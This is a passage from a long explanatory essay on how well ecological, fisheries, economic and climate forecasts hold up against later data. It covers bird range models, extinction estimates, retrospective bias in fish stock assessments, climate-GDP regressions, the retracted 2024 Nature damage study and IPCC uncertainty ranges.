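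Piirainen, Lehikoinen and colleagues (2023), in *Species distributions models may predict accurately future distributions*, trained a model on data from 1975 to 1999 for 120 bird species in Fennoscandia (Finland, Sweden and Norway). Its forecasts of where the birds would be in 2013–2016 matched the surveys well, but it predicted how their distributions had changed since 1996–1999 very poorly. Its performance was not strongly related to any trait of the birds, so the researchers could not tell beforehand which species it would predict accurately.

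Land use does not explain everything either. *Local colonisations and extinctions of European birds are poorly explained* (Howard, Marjakangas, Morán-Ordóñez and colleagues, 2023) compared two atlases of Europe's breeding birds, from 1985–1988 and 2013–2017, for 378 species. The centre of a typical species' range moved 2.4 kilometres a year between the two periods.

| | Typical speed | Typical direction |
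|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.4 km a year | slightly east of north, but varying widely |
| Model with climate only | 3.4 km a year | north |
| Model with climate and land cover | 2.2 km a year | slightly west of north |

The model that included land cover almost matched the typical speed, but its forecasts for individual species differed significantly from how they actually moved, in both speed and direction.

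The distance to the nearest square a bird had occupied throughout best predicted whether it would colonise a new square. When Howard and colleagues left out that distance and the distance from the centre of the range, the share of variation in colonisations they could explain fell from 59% to 17%. Climate change had a small effect. Some species, such as the brambling, followed the changing climate closely. The crested lark declined in parts of Europe where the climate had improved for it, because farming had changed. The white-tailed sea eagle spread because people stopped persecuting it and reintroduced it.

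Climate-based forecasts have done better at the easier task of predicting how groups of species will fare on average. In 2016 Philip Stephens and colleagues sorted common birds in Europe and the United States by whether the changing climate should have helped or harmed them. Since 1980 the birds it should have helped had fared better than the others in both regions. Averaging over many species cancels much of the noise from farming, hunting and chance, just as holding many shares evens out an investor's returns. The average is less useful to the manager of a single nature reserve, who needs to know what will happen to particular species there.

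All these tests cover a few decades of modest warming. *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* tests models against changes closer to those expected by 2100, using hindcasts of European forest trees over the past 12,000 years. In the climates least like today's, models that represent biological processes explicitly tended to outperform those fitted to distribution maps, which is a good reason to prefer them for long forecasts. However, the trees had thousands of years to spread across a continent not yet divided by motorways, so the hindcasts are weak evidence of how far a beech wood can move by 2100.

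### "Committed to extinction"

*Extinction risk from climate change* (Thomas, Cameron and colleagues, 2004) made the best-known forecast in this field. It used projected ranges for 1,103 plant and animal species, in regions covering about a fifth of the world's land, and predicted that 15–37% of them would be "committed to extinction" by 2050 under mid-range warming scenarios.

To estimate extinctions from shrinking ranges, they adapted the rule that the number of species is proportional to area raised to the power of 0.25. They did this in three ways. To illustrate, suppose one species' range shrinks from 1,000 square kilometres to 500 and another's from 100 to 10.

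| Method | Calculation | Share of species doomed |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the ranges | 1 − (510 ÷ 1,100)^0.25 | 17% |
| Average the proportions left | 1 − 0.3^0.25 | 26% |
| Work out each species' risk, then average | (15.9% + 43.8%) ÷ 2 | 30% |

In the real data, the choice of method mattered less than the assumption about dispersal. The three methods gave 15–20% if species could reach all the newly suitable places and 26–37% if they could not move at all.

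Thomas and colleagues stated that these figures were for species committed to extinction by 2050, not species that would have died out by then. A committed species is one whose range will have shrunk so much by 2050 that it will eventually disappear, and the study had no information on how long that takes. Suppose 24% of species are committed in 2050, the study's average for mid-range warming. If half of them die out within 50 years, 12% of all species will have gone by 2100. If it takes 500 years for half to go, with the same fraction of the remaining species dying out each year, only about 1.6% will have gone by then. Either count in 2100 would be consistent with the forecast. Newspapers that reported mass extinction by 2050 replaced the study's forecast with a different one that could be checked.

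Critics replied within months. Some pointed out that different types of model, fitted to the same European plants and run with the same warming, gave extinction estimates ranging from about 2% to 10%. Others thought the original estimate might be far too low because populations adapt to their local climate, so a species' Scottish populations may not tolerate heat that its Spanish populations can.

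Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell later criticized the area rule itself in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011). Ecologists had derived the rule by counting the species they found as they searched larger and larger areas, then used it in reverse to predict losses. If a species lives in 10 of 100 plots, scattered at random, someone searching plot by plot will find it after about 9 plots on average, but someone clearing the plots in random order will not eliminate it until about the 92nd. Hubbell told Scientific American, in *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, that using the rule in reverse assumes that any loss of population, however small, dooms a species.

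Jacob Bock Axelsen and colleagues defended the backward calculation, and He and Hubbell replied in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*. The plot example is convincing about immediate losses, but it does not refute the idea that species can be committed to extinction, because a species left in one plot out of 100 may well die out later. Using the rule to predict those later extinctions requires evidence about what happens to such remnants. Thomas and colleagues justified the rule by its success in predicting how many species become "extinct or threatened", but many threatened species will survive.

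The maps can also understate the risk. *Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk* tested the method on invented species in a simulated landscape, where the outcome was known. Some species died out while suitable habitat remained further north, because they had not spread fast enough to reach it.

### Newer estimates and the extinctions so far

*Climate change extinctions* (Urban, 2024) combined 485 studies containing more than five million projections. Averaged over all scenarios and methods, the projections put 7.6% of species at risk of extinction from climate change. The risk rises steeply with warming.

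| Warming above pre-industrial | Species projected to go extinct |
|---|---|
| 1.3°C | 1.6% |
| 1.5°C | 1.8% |
| 2.0°C | 2.7% |
| 2.7°C | about 5% |
| 4.3°C | 14.9% |
| 5.4°C | 29.7% |

Studies that used the area rule gave 27.4%, far more than any other approach, while models built on biological processes gave 4.1%. Urban cautions that the high figure may not be an overestimate, since the area rule includes rare species that other methods omit for lack of data. The estimates were 11.3% assuming no dispersal and 5.9% assuming unlimited dispersal.

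Urban reports that the uncertainty has shrunk by up to half since a 2015 assessment, which found almost the same average. The 95% range around the 7.6% is only 6.6 to 8.7%, but that range reflects the precision of the studies' average, not its accuracy. More than 80% of the studies used species distribution models fitted to present ranges, so they share the assumptions that did badly in the resurveys. As with climate models that share code, adding more such studies narrows the range without removing the shared error.

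Against these projections, Urban counts 19 recorded extinctions to which climate change contributed. One was the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent that lost its small Australian island to the rising sea. Climate's role was uncertain or secondary in most of the other cases.

If there are ten million species, the 1.6% projected for 1.3°C of warming is 160,000. Counting only the roughly 170,000 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has assessed for its Red List of threatened species is fairer, but 1.6% of those is still about 2,700, or 140 times the 19 recorded extinctions. Urban attributes the gap to unrecorded losses and to extinction debt, the delay between the damage and the death of a species' last member, which can last from years to millennia. Both are real, but a delay of unknown length could explain almost any gap, so the 19 extinctions neither confirm the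 projection nor count much against it.

Other recorded extinctions are also fewer than talk of a mass extinction would suggest. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* finds that people have so far wiped out under 2% of bird and mammal genera (groups of closely related species) and under 0.5% of genera in most other large groups. Few insects have been assessed, so their true losses could be larger.

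Some recent forecasts are still open-ended. *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change* finds that 115 of 1,002 plant species are already "heading for extinction" in Britain, rising to 137 by 2050 even with low emissions, but it gives no year for any loss. Others set a date, such as *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes*, which projects that 517 of 9,873 bird species will die out within 100 years if all present threats continue, more than three times the number recorded since 1500. If those losses were spread evenly, about five species would die out each year, so ornithologists could begin to check the figure within decades, though they often wait many years before declaring a species extinct.

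A quicker check is to track how species move between Red List categories. *Anthropocene Imperilment of Ancient Diversity and Evolutionary Potential in Terrestrial Vertebrates* estimated that a bird classed as "vulnerable" has an expected 1,693 years left. An analysis of how 11,064 bird species changed category between 1988 and 2016 gave 1,691 years. This agreement is limited evidence for the forecast, because the second figure is itself extrapolated from 28 years of changes and assumes that they will continue at the same pace. For birds of least concern, the two estimates were 8,953 and 3,347 years.

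### Fish stocks and the estimates that later assessments revised

Governments set fishing quotas using stock assessments, models that estimate the tonnage of fish in the sea. A typical model follows each year's young through life, subtracting the fish that boats catch and an assumed share that die naturally. Modellers adjust it to match catch records and, where they exist, scientific surveys.

Once a generation of fish has died out, modellers can work backwards from the recorded catch to estimate how many there were. Most of a generation born three years ago is still in the sea, so the estimate for the latest year is the least certain, and managers use that estimate to set the quota. When later assessments keep revising it in the same direction, fisheries scientists call this retrospective bias.

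Better fishing equipment can cause a model to overestimate a fish stock and later revise that estimate down. Suppose boats land 10 tonnes a day in both 2015 and 2020, but they maintain that catch only because new sonar helps them find the remaining shoals. A model that uses catch per day to measure abundance will show a steady stock. If landings have collapsed by 2025, the model can fit them only by lowering its estimate for 2020.

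*Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) looked for such revisions in 230 fish stocks. It compared 756 estimates of stock size, each for the final year of an older assessment, with the most recent assessment's estimate for the same year. To make stocks comparable, it divided each estimate by the largest size the stock had ever reached.

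On average, the older assessments' estimates of stock size were 11.5% higher than the latest ones. They were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. In 8.5% of assessments, the old figure was more than double the new one. Two successive assessments of the same stock typically differed by a factor of 1.4 for the same year. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, the factor was about 1.5, far outside the margins of error published with the models.

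Overfished stocks had the worst revisions. Their assessments often ended with an upturn that disappeared from later versions, and the next assessment would show a new one. Edgar and colleagues call these "phantom recoveries". A flat line appears to rise if only its last point is too high, so a manager could think the stock was improving as well as healthier than it was. If current assessments have the same bias, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed to below a tenth of their peak, rather than the 13 that the assessments show.

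Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, support this conclusion and argue that current models overestimate how productive fish stocks are and how quickly they recover. By contrast, Ray Hilborn and colleagues found in 2020 that intensively managed stocks were increasing on average. The latest assessments used by Edgar and colleagues also show a rise, from 35% of peak size in 2006 to 47% in 2017, but estimates for the most recent years are the most likely to be revised.

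Nobody knows the true size of any of these stocks, so the study measures disagreement between old and new estimates. The new estimates use more data and are probably better on average, but they also have errors. Those errors matter most for the finding about overfished stocks, because Edgar and colleagues used the latest assessments to classify stocks as overfished.

Sorting stocks by their new assessments can make unbiased old assessments look too high for depleted stocks and too low for healthy ones. If many stocks were all truly at 40% of their peak, and old and new assessments each had an independent random error of 10 points and no bias, the stocks that the new assessments put below 40% would average 32% in those assessments and 40% in the old ones. The old assessments would seem to have overstated these stocks by a quarter and understated the stocks above 40% by about 17%. Edgar and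 colleagues found the same pattern. Their results changed little when they identified the overfished stocks from an earlier year, which weakens sorting as an explanation but doesn't exclude it, since errors in neighbouring years tend to be correlated. Sorting cannot explain the 11.5% average for all 230 stocks, which did not depend on it.

Fisheries scientists knew about retrospective bias long before 2024. Their standard check, which Robert Mohn proposed in 1999, is to remove the latest years of data one at a time, rerun the model each time and average the proportional errors in the final-year estimates. In 2015 Felipe Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues suggested treating an average overestimate of more than 20% as a warning for long-lived species, and 30% for short-lived ones. The typical overestimate of 11.5% is below both thresholds, though many individual stocks would exceed theirs. In New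 England, assessors reduce the latest estimate when past bias has been large enough.

Mohn's check uses the same model throughout, so it misses errors that scientists find only when they change the model. Edgar and colleagues included these errors by comparing published assessments. A fund manager doesn't have this problem, because last year's closing price does not change when somebody improves the method of calculating it.

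### The Limits to Growth after fifty years

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, based on World3, a computer model linking the world's population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution. The model projected that if people carried on as before, growth would continue into the twenty-first century, and then industry, food and population would collapse.

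In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared four *Limits to Growth* scenarios with data on ten measures, including birth rates, food production and industrial output.

| Scenario | What it assumes | What follows | Match with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | past behaviour continues | collapse as resources run short | not among the two closest |
| Business as usual, more resources | twice the resources | collapse from pollution | among the two closest |
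| Comprehensive technology | very rapid innovation | decline without collapse | among the two closest |
| Stabilised world | innovation and a deliberate end to growth | no large decline | least close |

Only one of the two best-matching scenarios ends in collapse, and Herrington noted that the differences in fit were often small. Many people still took the result as evidence that the world is on course to collapse. In earlier comparisons, Graham Turner had found that the original business-as-usual scenario matched best, but it was not in Herrington's top two.

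The four scenarios diverge strongly only after about 2020, so they could hardly have given a clear result. For example, one quantity might grow by 3% a year for ever, while another starts at the same size and rate but slows as it approaches a ceiling of twenty times that size. The second would be 1% smaller than the first after 20 years, about 5% smaller after 40 and 45% smaller after a century. Forty years of world statistics would not reliably reveal a 5% gap, particularly in something as hard to define as total pollution, for which Herrington had to use substitutes such as carbon dioxide and plastic.

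The match is also weaker evidence than fifty years of successful forecasting would be. Herrington took the scenarios from a version of World3 revised in 2004, whose builders already knew what had happened in the first three decades. Growth in population and industry was also easy to forecast in 1972. The controversial part of the book was the downturn, and in the two scenarios closest to the data, growth stops within about a decade of Herrington's study. The 2030s will therefore test World3 much better than the previous half-century did. A narrower, dated forecast, like the one behind Paul Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon on metal prices, would have been far easier to score.

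### Forecasts that ecologists can score within weeks

Some ecologists now forecast the next few days or weeks, as meteorologists do, and update their forecasts when new measurements arrive. Since 2021 the Ecological Forecasting Initiative, a network of researchers, has run an open contest using data from the National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON), which monitors 81 sites across the United States. Entrants predict quantities such as lake temperature, forest greenness, and beetle and tick numbers before anyone measures them. They have to give probabilities, and the organisers compare the forecasts with simple benchmarks such as the historical average for that day of the year.

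Those benchmarks are hard to beat. Freya Olsson and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100,000 forecasts for seven lakes, made 1 to 30 days ahead during 2023. Only 10 of 29 models beat the benchmarks for water temperature, and 6 of 15 for dissolved oxygen. Temperature forecasts became less skilful at longer lead times. The best models tended to represent physical processes and to use air temperature, so they depended on weather forecasts, which lose most of their skill within about two weeks. These models beat the benchmarks by the most at lakes where conditions were unlike those of previous years.

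In the contest's first round on spring greenness, Kathryn Wheeler and colleagues (2024) compared eighteen models across eight forests. Forecasts were again better at short range, and the historical average for each day of the year had the highest skill.

In 2018 David Harris, Shawn Taylor and Ethan White hindcast the number of bird species at 1,237 American sites for each of ten years, using six methods. All six methods explained more than half of the variation, mostly because some sites always have more species than others. None consistently beat the assumption that each site would keep its usual number.

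A model that forecasts poorly thirty days ahead will not necessarily do worse for 2100. In the toy climate model of Risbey and colleagues, projections gained skill only as the warming built up. As springs get warmer, the historical average for a date in April will become a worse forecast of greenness, and a model that includes temperature should then do better. But ecologists will have to show that this happens, which will take more than a few seasons of forecasting contests. Also, 100,000 forecasts for seven lakes in one year are not 100,000 independent tests, because the same hot week affects many of them.

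Repeated forecasting is more useful for checking whether a modeller's probabilities are accurate. If measurements fall outside the 90% range one day in three, the modeller will know by the end of the season and can widen the range. That corrects for errors that appear within weeks, such as a wrong weather forecast or a faulty sensor, but not for a forest's failure to produce seedlings or the arrival of a new insect pest. A forester who starts making yearly forecasts for one wood now will have 24 results by 2050, but most of the trees will be the ones standing there today.

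## Estimates of the economic damage from warming

Economists who estimate the cost of warming usually compare hot and cool years within the same country, whereas ecologists forecast the effects of climate change by comparing places with different climates. The economists' method resembles a regression of stock returns on dividend yields, but with a country's yearly economic growth as the outcome and its weather as the predictor.

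Forecasts of economic damage from warming are even harder to score than temperature forecasts. Suppose an economist predicts that warming will lower world income in 2050 by 10%. Statisticians will be able to measure income in 2050, but not what it would have been without warming. Economists therefore have to judge the forecast mainly by how well the regression behind it performs on past data.

### From a hot year to a loss in 2100

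The regression uses each country's average temperature and its GDP per person, the value of everything it produces divided by its population. Economists subtract each country's usual growth so that they aren't comparing Norway with Nigeria. They then subtract each year's average growth across all countries to remove worldwide booms and slumps. If a country that normally grows by 2% tends to grow by 1% in years 1°C hotter than usual, they estimate that an extra degree reduces growth by one percentage point.

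In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel fitted a curve on which growth is highest at an average temperature of 13°C. They then projected each country's income year by year:

GDP per person = last year's GDP per person × (1 + normal growth + effect of temperature)

"Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production" (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) estimated that unmitigated warming would leave world income 23% lower in 2100 than it would be without warming. The paper fitted a curve relating a country's economic growth to its temperature. It then calculated the effect of warming on each country's growth as the difference between the curve's values at the projected temperature and at the country's 1980–2010 average.

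This calculation assumes that each year of a permanently hotter climate does as much damage as an isolated hot year. It will overstate the damage if farmers who lose a crop in one hot summer switch to a hardier crop when every summer is hot, and understate it if a reservoir that survives one drought runs dry after five in a row.

The result also depends heavily on whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth rate. A hot year might cut a country's growth from 2% to 1%. If heat only reduces what fields and workers produce that year, output recovers when temperatures return to normal, and growth is about 3% the next year. If heat also cuts investment or slows the spread of technology, growth returns only to 2%, and output stays permanently below its earlier path. Growth in the hot year is the same in both cases, but the implied losses from a lasting rise of 1°C are very different.

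| Years at 1°C warmer | Loss if heat lowers the level of output | Loss if heat lowers growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 25 | 1% | 22% |
| 75 | 1% | 52% |

To distinguish a temporary loss of output from a lasting one, economists have to detect a rebound in growth of about one percentage point in the year after a hot year, in data where growth typically varies by six percentage points.

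### Eight hundred versions of one regression

In *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) tested how much of this can be settled with the available data. They fitted 800 models to data for 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. The models covered every combination of five ways of representing temperature (including leaving it out), five for rainfall, four for whether the weather affects the growth or the level of GDP and for how long, and eight for other trends in the economy.

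They compared the models by cross-validation, fitting each model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. In one version they fitted each model to about twenty years of data, tested it on the next five years, and repeated this for five different periods. They had already subtracted the country and year averages from the data, so the test measured how well weather explained the remaining ups and downs, not whether anyone could have forecast growth.

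Changing the temperature formula, or dropping temperature altogether, altered the typical error by less than 1% in models without a separate trend for each country. Adding country trends made the predictions worse. The 2015 model, which includes these trends, had a typical error of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 5.0 to 5.4 for the models without them.

Newell and colleagues then discarded every model whose predictions were significantly worse than the others'. This left 32 to 60 models, depending on how they had split the data. The remaining models included growth models, level models and models with no temperature effect at all, but the 2015 model was discarded under every split. For about 4.3°C of warming by 2100, the remaining growth models gave a 95% range from an 84% loss of world GDP to a 359% gain. The level models gave a range from an 8.5% loss to a 1.8% gain, with most estimates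 around a loss of 1–3%.

One reason for the wide spread is that the world's largest economies are close to the temperature at which the curves peak. The United States, Japan and China had average temperatures of about 14°C in 2010. If growth is highest at 13°C, 2°C of warming takes them from one degree above the best temperature to three degrees above it, which harms their economies. One of the surviving models puts the peak at 15.4°C, so the same warming brings them closer to it and they benefit. The 95% range for that peak ran from 7.8 to 30°C. The 2015 model was also sensitive to small changes in the data. Its estimated loss rose from 23% to 49% when Newell and colleagues refitted it to a sample about 4% smaller.

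Newell and colleagues favour level effects over growth effects because, in models that follow the economy for several years after a hot year, later gains roughly cancel the initial loss. This pattern is reasonable evidence against the most extreme forecasts, though cross-validation alone could not rule out growth effects.

The test also doesn't show that warming is harmless, because it had little chance of detecting even a serious effect. Suppose growth varies by 5 percentage points and temperature by 0.5°C from year to year. If temperature explains just 0.4% of the variation in growth, each extra degree lowers growth that year by about 0.6 percentage points, but including temperature in the model reduces its typical error by only 0.2%. After 75 years at 1°C warmer, income would be 0.6% lower if heat affects only the level of income, and about 36% lower if it affects the growth rate. An investor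 can still use a relationship this weak to predict monthly stock returns, but a government setting a carbon tax has to know how large the effect is and whether it lasts.

In a newer test, *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026) used many more weather variables, starting with 708 possible predictors that included humidity, wind and tropical cyclones. They chose and fitted models on data up to 2006 and tested them on later years. The best of their 24 main experiments explained 0.19% of the variation in growth in the test years, and a random prediction would match that score 2% of the time. The 2% figure overstates the strength of the result because it doesn't account for picking the best of 24 experiments.

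The curve relating growth to temperature, fitted in the usual way, made slightly worse predictions than a model that ignored the weather. Schötz and colleagues found that this relationship had weakened greatly after 1992, whereas Newell and colleagues had found no significant change between the two halves of their data. Stock-return predictors fade partly because traders act on them, but that can't explain a weaker link between temperature and growth. Economies may have come to depend less on farming, or the early relationship may have been partly due to chance. Neither explanation would justify extending the old relationship to 2100.

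### The retracted *Nature* paper

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They used data for regions within countries, added measures such as day-to-day swings in temperature, and estimated how long the effects on growth last. They projected that climate change would make world income 19% lower within 26 years than it would otherwise be, a loss of $38 trillion a year by 2049. They projected a 62% loss for 2100, which critics quoted by Retraction Watch (2025) described as roughly three times larger than similar earlier estimates.

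The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, soon adopted the results in its climate scenarios. Regulators use these scenarios in stress tests, in which banks estimate how much they would lose in bad conditions. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan had used earlier versions, according to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*. In November 2024, NGFS (2024) announced a new damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output, taken from the *Nature* paper. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* puts the resulting losses at 15% of world GDP by 2050 and 30% by 2100, three times the network's earlier figures.

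Hsiang, one of the three economists behind the 2015 estimate, joined Thomas Bearpark and Dylan Hogan in checking the paper. They removed one country at a time from its data, and the Daily Herald reports that only removing Uzbekistan made much difference. The data showed Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90% in 2000 and, according to Fergana's *Nature*, growing by over 90% in some regions in 2010. World Bank figures show no such swings. Removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss for 2100 from 62% to 23% and the loss for 2050 from 19% to 6%, according to Environmental Health News' *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*.

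The error was in a currency conversion. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995–1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency, so the data contained a huge jump between the two sources. A regression gives such a jump great weight because it minimises squared errors. In the logarithms that economists use for growth, a 90% fall is about 46 times as large as an ordinary deviation of 5%, so its square is over 2,000 times as large. If the year of the false collapse also had unusual weather, the regression will attribute much of the collapse to the weather.

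Mistakes of this kind are fairly common. Schötz and colleagues found that an early version of a regional database compiled by Wenz, Kotz and others showed output per person in Madrid falling by almost 90% in 1995. A later version shows a rise of 5%.

Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, published a separate criticism of the paper's statistics. Regions of one country go through the same recessions, so their results are far from independent. He argued that properly accounting for this dependence made the findings statistically insignificant.

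### Revision and retraction

Kotz and his co-authors broadly accepted the criticisms. They corrected Uzbekistan's figures, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a term for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their central estimate for mid-century fell from 19% to 17%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%.

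The small change in the central estimate offers only limited reassurance. Removing Uzbekistan from the original analysis had cut the estimated loss to 6%, and the revision reached 17% by changing the model as well as correcting the data. In Newell and colleagues' comparison, the choice of trend controls was among those that affected damage estimates most. PIK states that each change responded to a point raised by the critics, and that removing Uzbekistan now leaves the estimate within the main range. But the researchers knew the original result when they revised the model, so the similar new result isn't independent confirmation.

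Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection, because growth in regions of the same economic zone is correlated even when the regions are far apart. Kotz and his co-authors replied that the correlations weakened with distance. The later paper by Schötz and colleagues supports his point at the level of countries. The average correlation in growth was 0.36 between European Union members that don't share a border, compared with 0.15 between neighbouring countries worldwide.

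*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts full responsibility for the oversight and says the researchers will submit a new version for peer review. The same day, NGFS (2025) warned users about the affected figures and promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. Its short-term scenarios and most of its estimates of the cost of moving away from fossil fuels did not depend on the paper.

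The network added that its scenarios "are not forecasts". A stress test can use an unlikely scenario, but a bank preparing for a 15% loss of world output needs to know whether that figure reflects a real danger or results from the way currencies were converted.

Critics found the Uzbekistan error by leaving out one country at a time, so the same test would have caught it before publication. Leaving out years might also have caught it, if the estimates had changed sharply once the year 2000 was included. Leaving out randomly chosen observations would have been less reliable, because the false collapse in Uzbekistan's data could have dominated every model's test errors.

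Such tests might not have exposed the correlation between regions. If a recession hits all of Spain and the researcher fits a model to half of its regions and tests it on the others, the test data are not independent of the training data, and a good score may be misleading. Holding out whole years is better, but a few test years provide only a few separate results. No split of past data can show whether economies respond to lasting warming as they do to a hot year, because the held-out years contain the same kind of short-lived weather changes as the training years.

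When the critics removed Uzbekistan from the data, the estimated damage for 2100 fell to 23%, but that figure is not established either. They noted that it agreed with earlier research, but the well-known 2015 estimate of 23% came from the model that Newell and colleagues rejected in every test.

### Estimates from global temperature

Subtracting each year's average across all countries may remove some of the damage along with the booms and slumps. If a warm ocean brings droughts and storms that cost every country 1% of output, and unusual heat costs Spain another 0.2%, the standard regression measures only the 0.2%.

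Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, studied how the world economy responds to unexpected changes in global temperature, including over the oceans. Using data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, they estimated that a 1°C shock lowers world GDP per person by 14% after six years, with a 95% range of 6–22%. The estimate was 18% for a smaller set of countries with data going back to 1860. Because these shocks partly fade, they calculated a larger loss, between 22% and 34%, for a permanent rise of 1°C. When they applied the same method to each country's own temperature, the estimated loss was about 3%.

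They attribute the difference to extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which follow global temperature more closely than local temperature and account for about half of the estimated effect. In their economic model, warming that reaches 3°C above pre-industrial levels in 2100 makes income per person 53% lower than if warming had stopped in 2024, with a 95% range of 29–77%.

The obvious weakness is that the world has only one global temperature each year, however many countries are in the data. Bilal and Känzig's shocks last two years, so the sixty years from 1960 contain at most about thirty separate ones. Some may have coincided by chance with oil crises or financial crashes. Bilal and Känzig's estimates changed little when they adjusted for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, tried shorter periods, and excluded El Niños and volcanic eruptions. These checks make a coincidence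 less likely, but they all use data from the same few decades.

The estimates also involve a large extrapolation. If a typical natural shock is 0.1°C, the 14% figure is an effect of about 1.4% multiplied by ten. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that they have to assume the relationship holds for larger changes, and for changes that people expect.

Bilal and Känzig's headline estimate rose from a 12% loss per degree of warming in a November 2024 draft to "over 20%" in the January 2026 version. Most of the increase probably comes from reporting the effect of a permanent temperature rise instead of a temporary shock, since their estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide hardly changed ($1,367 in the draft and over $1,200 later). Readers who saw only the headline figures could easily have thought that the evidence now pointed to much greater damage.

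The Flossbach von Storch Research Institute, which belongs to an investment company, accused Bilal and Känzig of concealing the uncertainty of their main finding. The accusation does not fairly describe the 2026 version of their paper, which gives wide ranges in its introduction. But those ranges reflect the limited data more than doubt about the method, and Owen and Schneider's *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages* treats the assumptions as a separate issue from the uncertainty. Bilal and Känzig calculate that world income per person would already be over 20% higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. An economist who prefers the 3% estimate would give a far smaller figure, and measuring today's economy cannot show which is right.

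### What a better temperature forecast would add

Bilal and Känzig estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does over $1,200 of damage. Varying climate sensitivity by a factor of two in either direction gives a range of $600 to $2,400, while replacing global temperature with local temperature in their regression reduces the estimate to $149. Knowing the climate sensitivity exactly would therefore reduce the uncertainty, but it would leave an eightfold disagreement about the damage from warming.

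That disagreement affects whether the United States would benefit from cutting emissions without other countries. Bilal and Känzig put the average cost of cutting emissions at $80 a tonne. If each tonne does $149 of damage worldwide, the United States would spend more than it gained, because other countries would share the benefit. At $1,200 a tonne, its own share of the benefit would exceed the cost.

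Climate models have projected global temperature well, but they have been less accurate for some other climate variables used in damage models. Schötz and colleagues' methods most consistently selected the previous year's peak humidity as a predictor, and climate models have wrongly projected moister air over many dry regions. A damage forecast that used humidity would include that error even if the global temperature projection were exactly right.

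Economists could still publish predictions about the next few years, as the early climate modellers did. Suppose the current El Niño raises global temperature by an unexpected 0.2°C for two years. Bilal and Känzig's estimate then implies that six years later, world GDP per person will be about 2.8% lower than it would otherwise have been. If world growth varies by 1.5 percentage points a year, with each year independent of the others, chance alone typically moves GDP by about 3.7% over six years. Economists would need about seven such episodes to distinguish the predicted loss from no loss, which would take roughly 35 years if one came every five years.

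## How well calibrated expert judgement is

Climate scientists can't wait until 2100 to learn whether their models' ranges are too narrow, so they have to judge how far to trust those ranges. Under the highest emission scenario, the models' 90% range for warming in 2081–2100 was 2.6 to 4.8°C above the 1986–2005 average. The IPCC's 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* kept those limits but called the range "likely", which the IPCC defines as a chance of at least 66%. This is the discount mentioned earlier, and it appears in a footnote.

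On a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.64 standard deviations of the middle, and 66% lie within 0.95. Keeping the limits but lowering the confidence to 66% is therefore equivalent to multiplying the standard deviation by about 1.7, which would give a 90% range of 1.8 to 5.6°C. The footnote cites additional uncertainties and differing confidence in models, but gives no calculation. Thompson and Smith point out that the scientists who made this judgement had worked on the models, and that it affects the result far more than the thousands of hours spent refining the models' range. They add that accepting the models' range unchanged would also have been a judgement, that the models' structure is perfect.

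For the nearer period of 2016–2035, the IPCC lowered the models' range instead of relabelling it, giving a likely warming of 0.3 to 0.7°C above 1986–2005. Hawkins's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* shows several estimates that the IPCC compared, including one that added the models' rates of warming to the observed temperature in 2012. But 2012 fell during the "hiatus", a period of slow warming, so that starting point was low.

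The midpoint of 2016–2035 is the start of 2026, so present warming roughly indicates the average for the whole period. Human-induced warming reached 1.37°C above the pre-industrial level in 2025. The 1986–2005 average was 0.61°C above that level by the IPCC's 2013 figures and about 0.69°C by its later ones, so warming since then has been 0.68 to 0.76°C. This puts the 2016–2035 average on course for the top of the IPCC's range or just above it. A range with a two-in-three chance of being right should miss one time in three, so a narrow miss would not be a serious failure, but the scientists would probably have done better to keep the models' range unchanged.

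### What the IPCC did in 2021

By 2021, several new models had such high climate sensitivity that the IPCC could no longer use the models' raw range, even with lower confidence. Instead, it estimated climate sensitivity from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, ancient climates, and emergent constraints. It then put the resulting 90% range, 2 to 5°C, into a simple energy-balance model and combined the results with those of studies that had adjusted the full-scale models' projections to agree with past warming.

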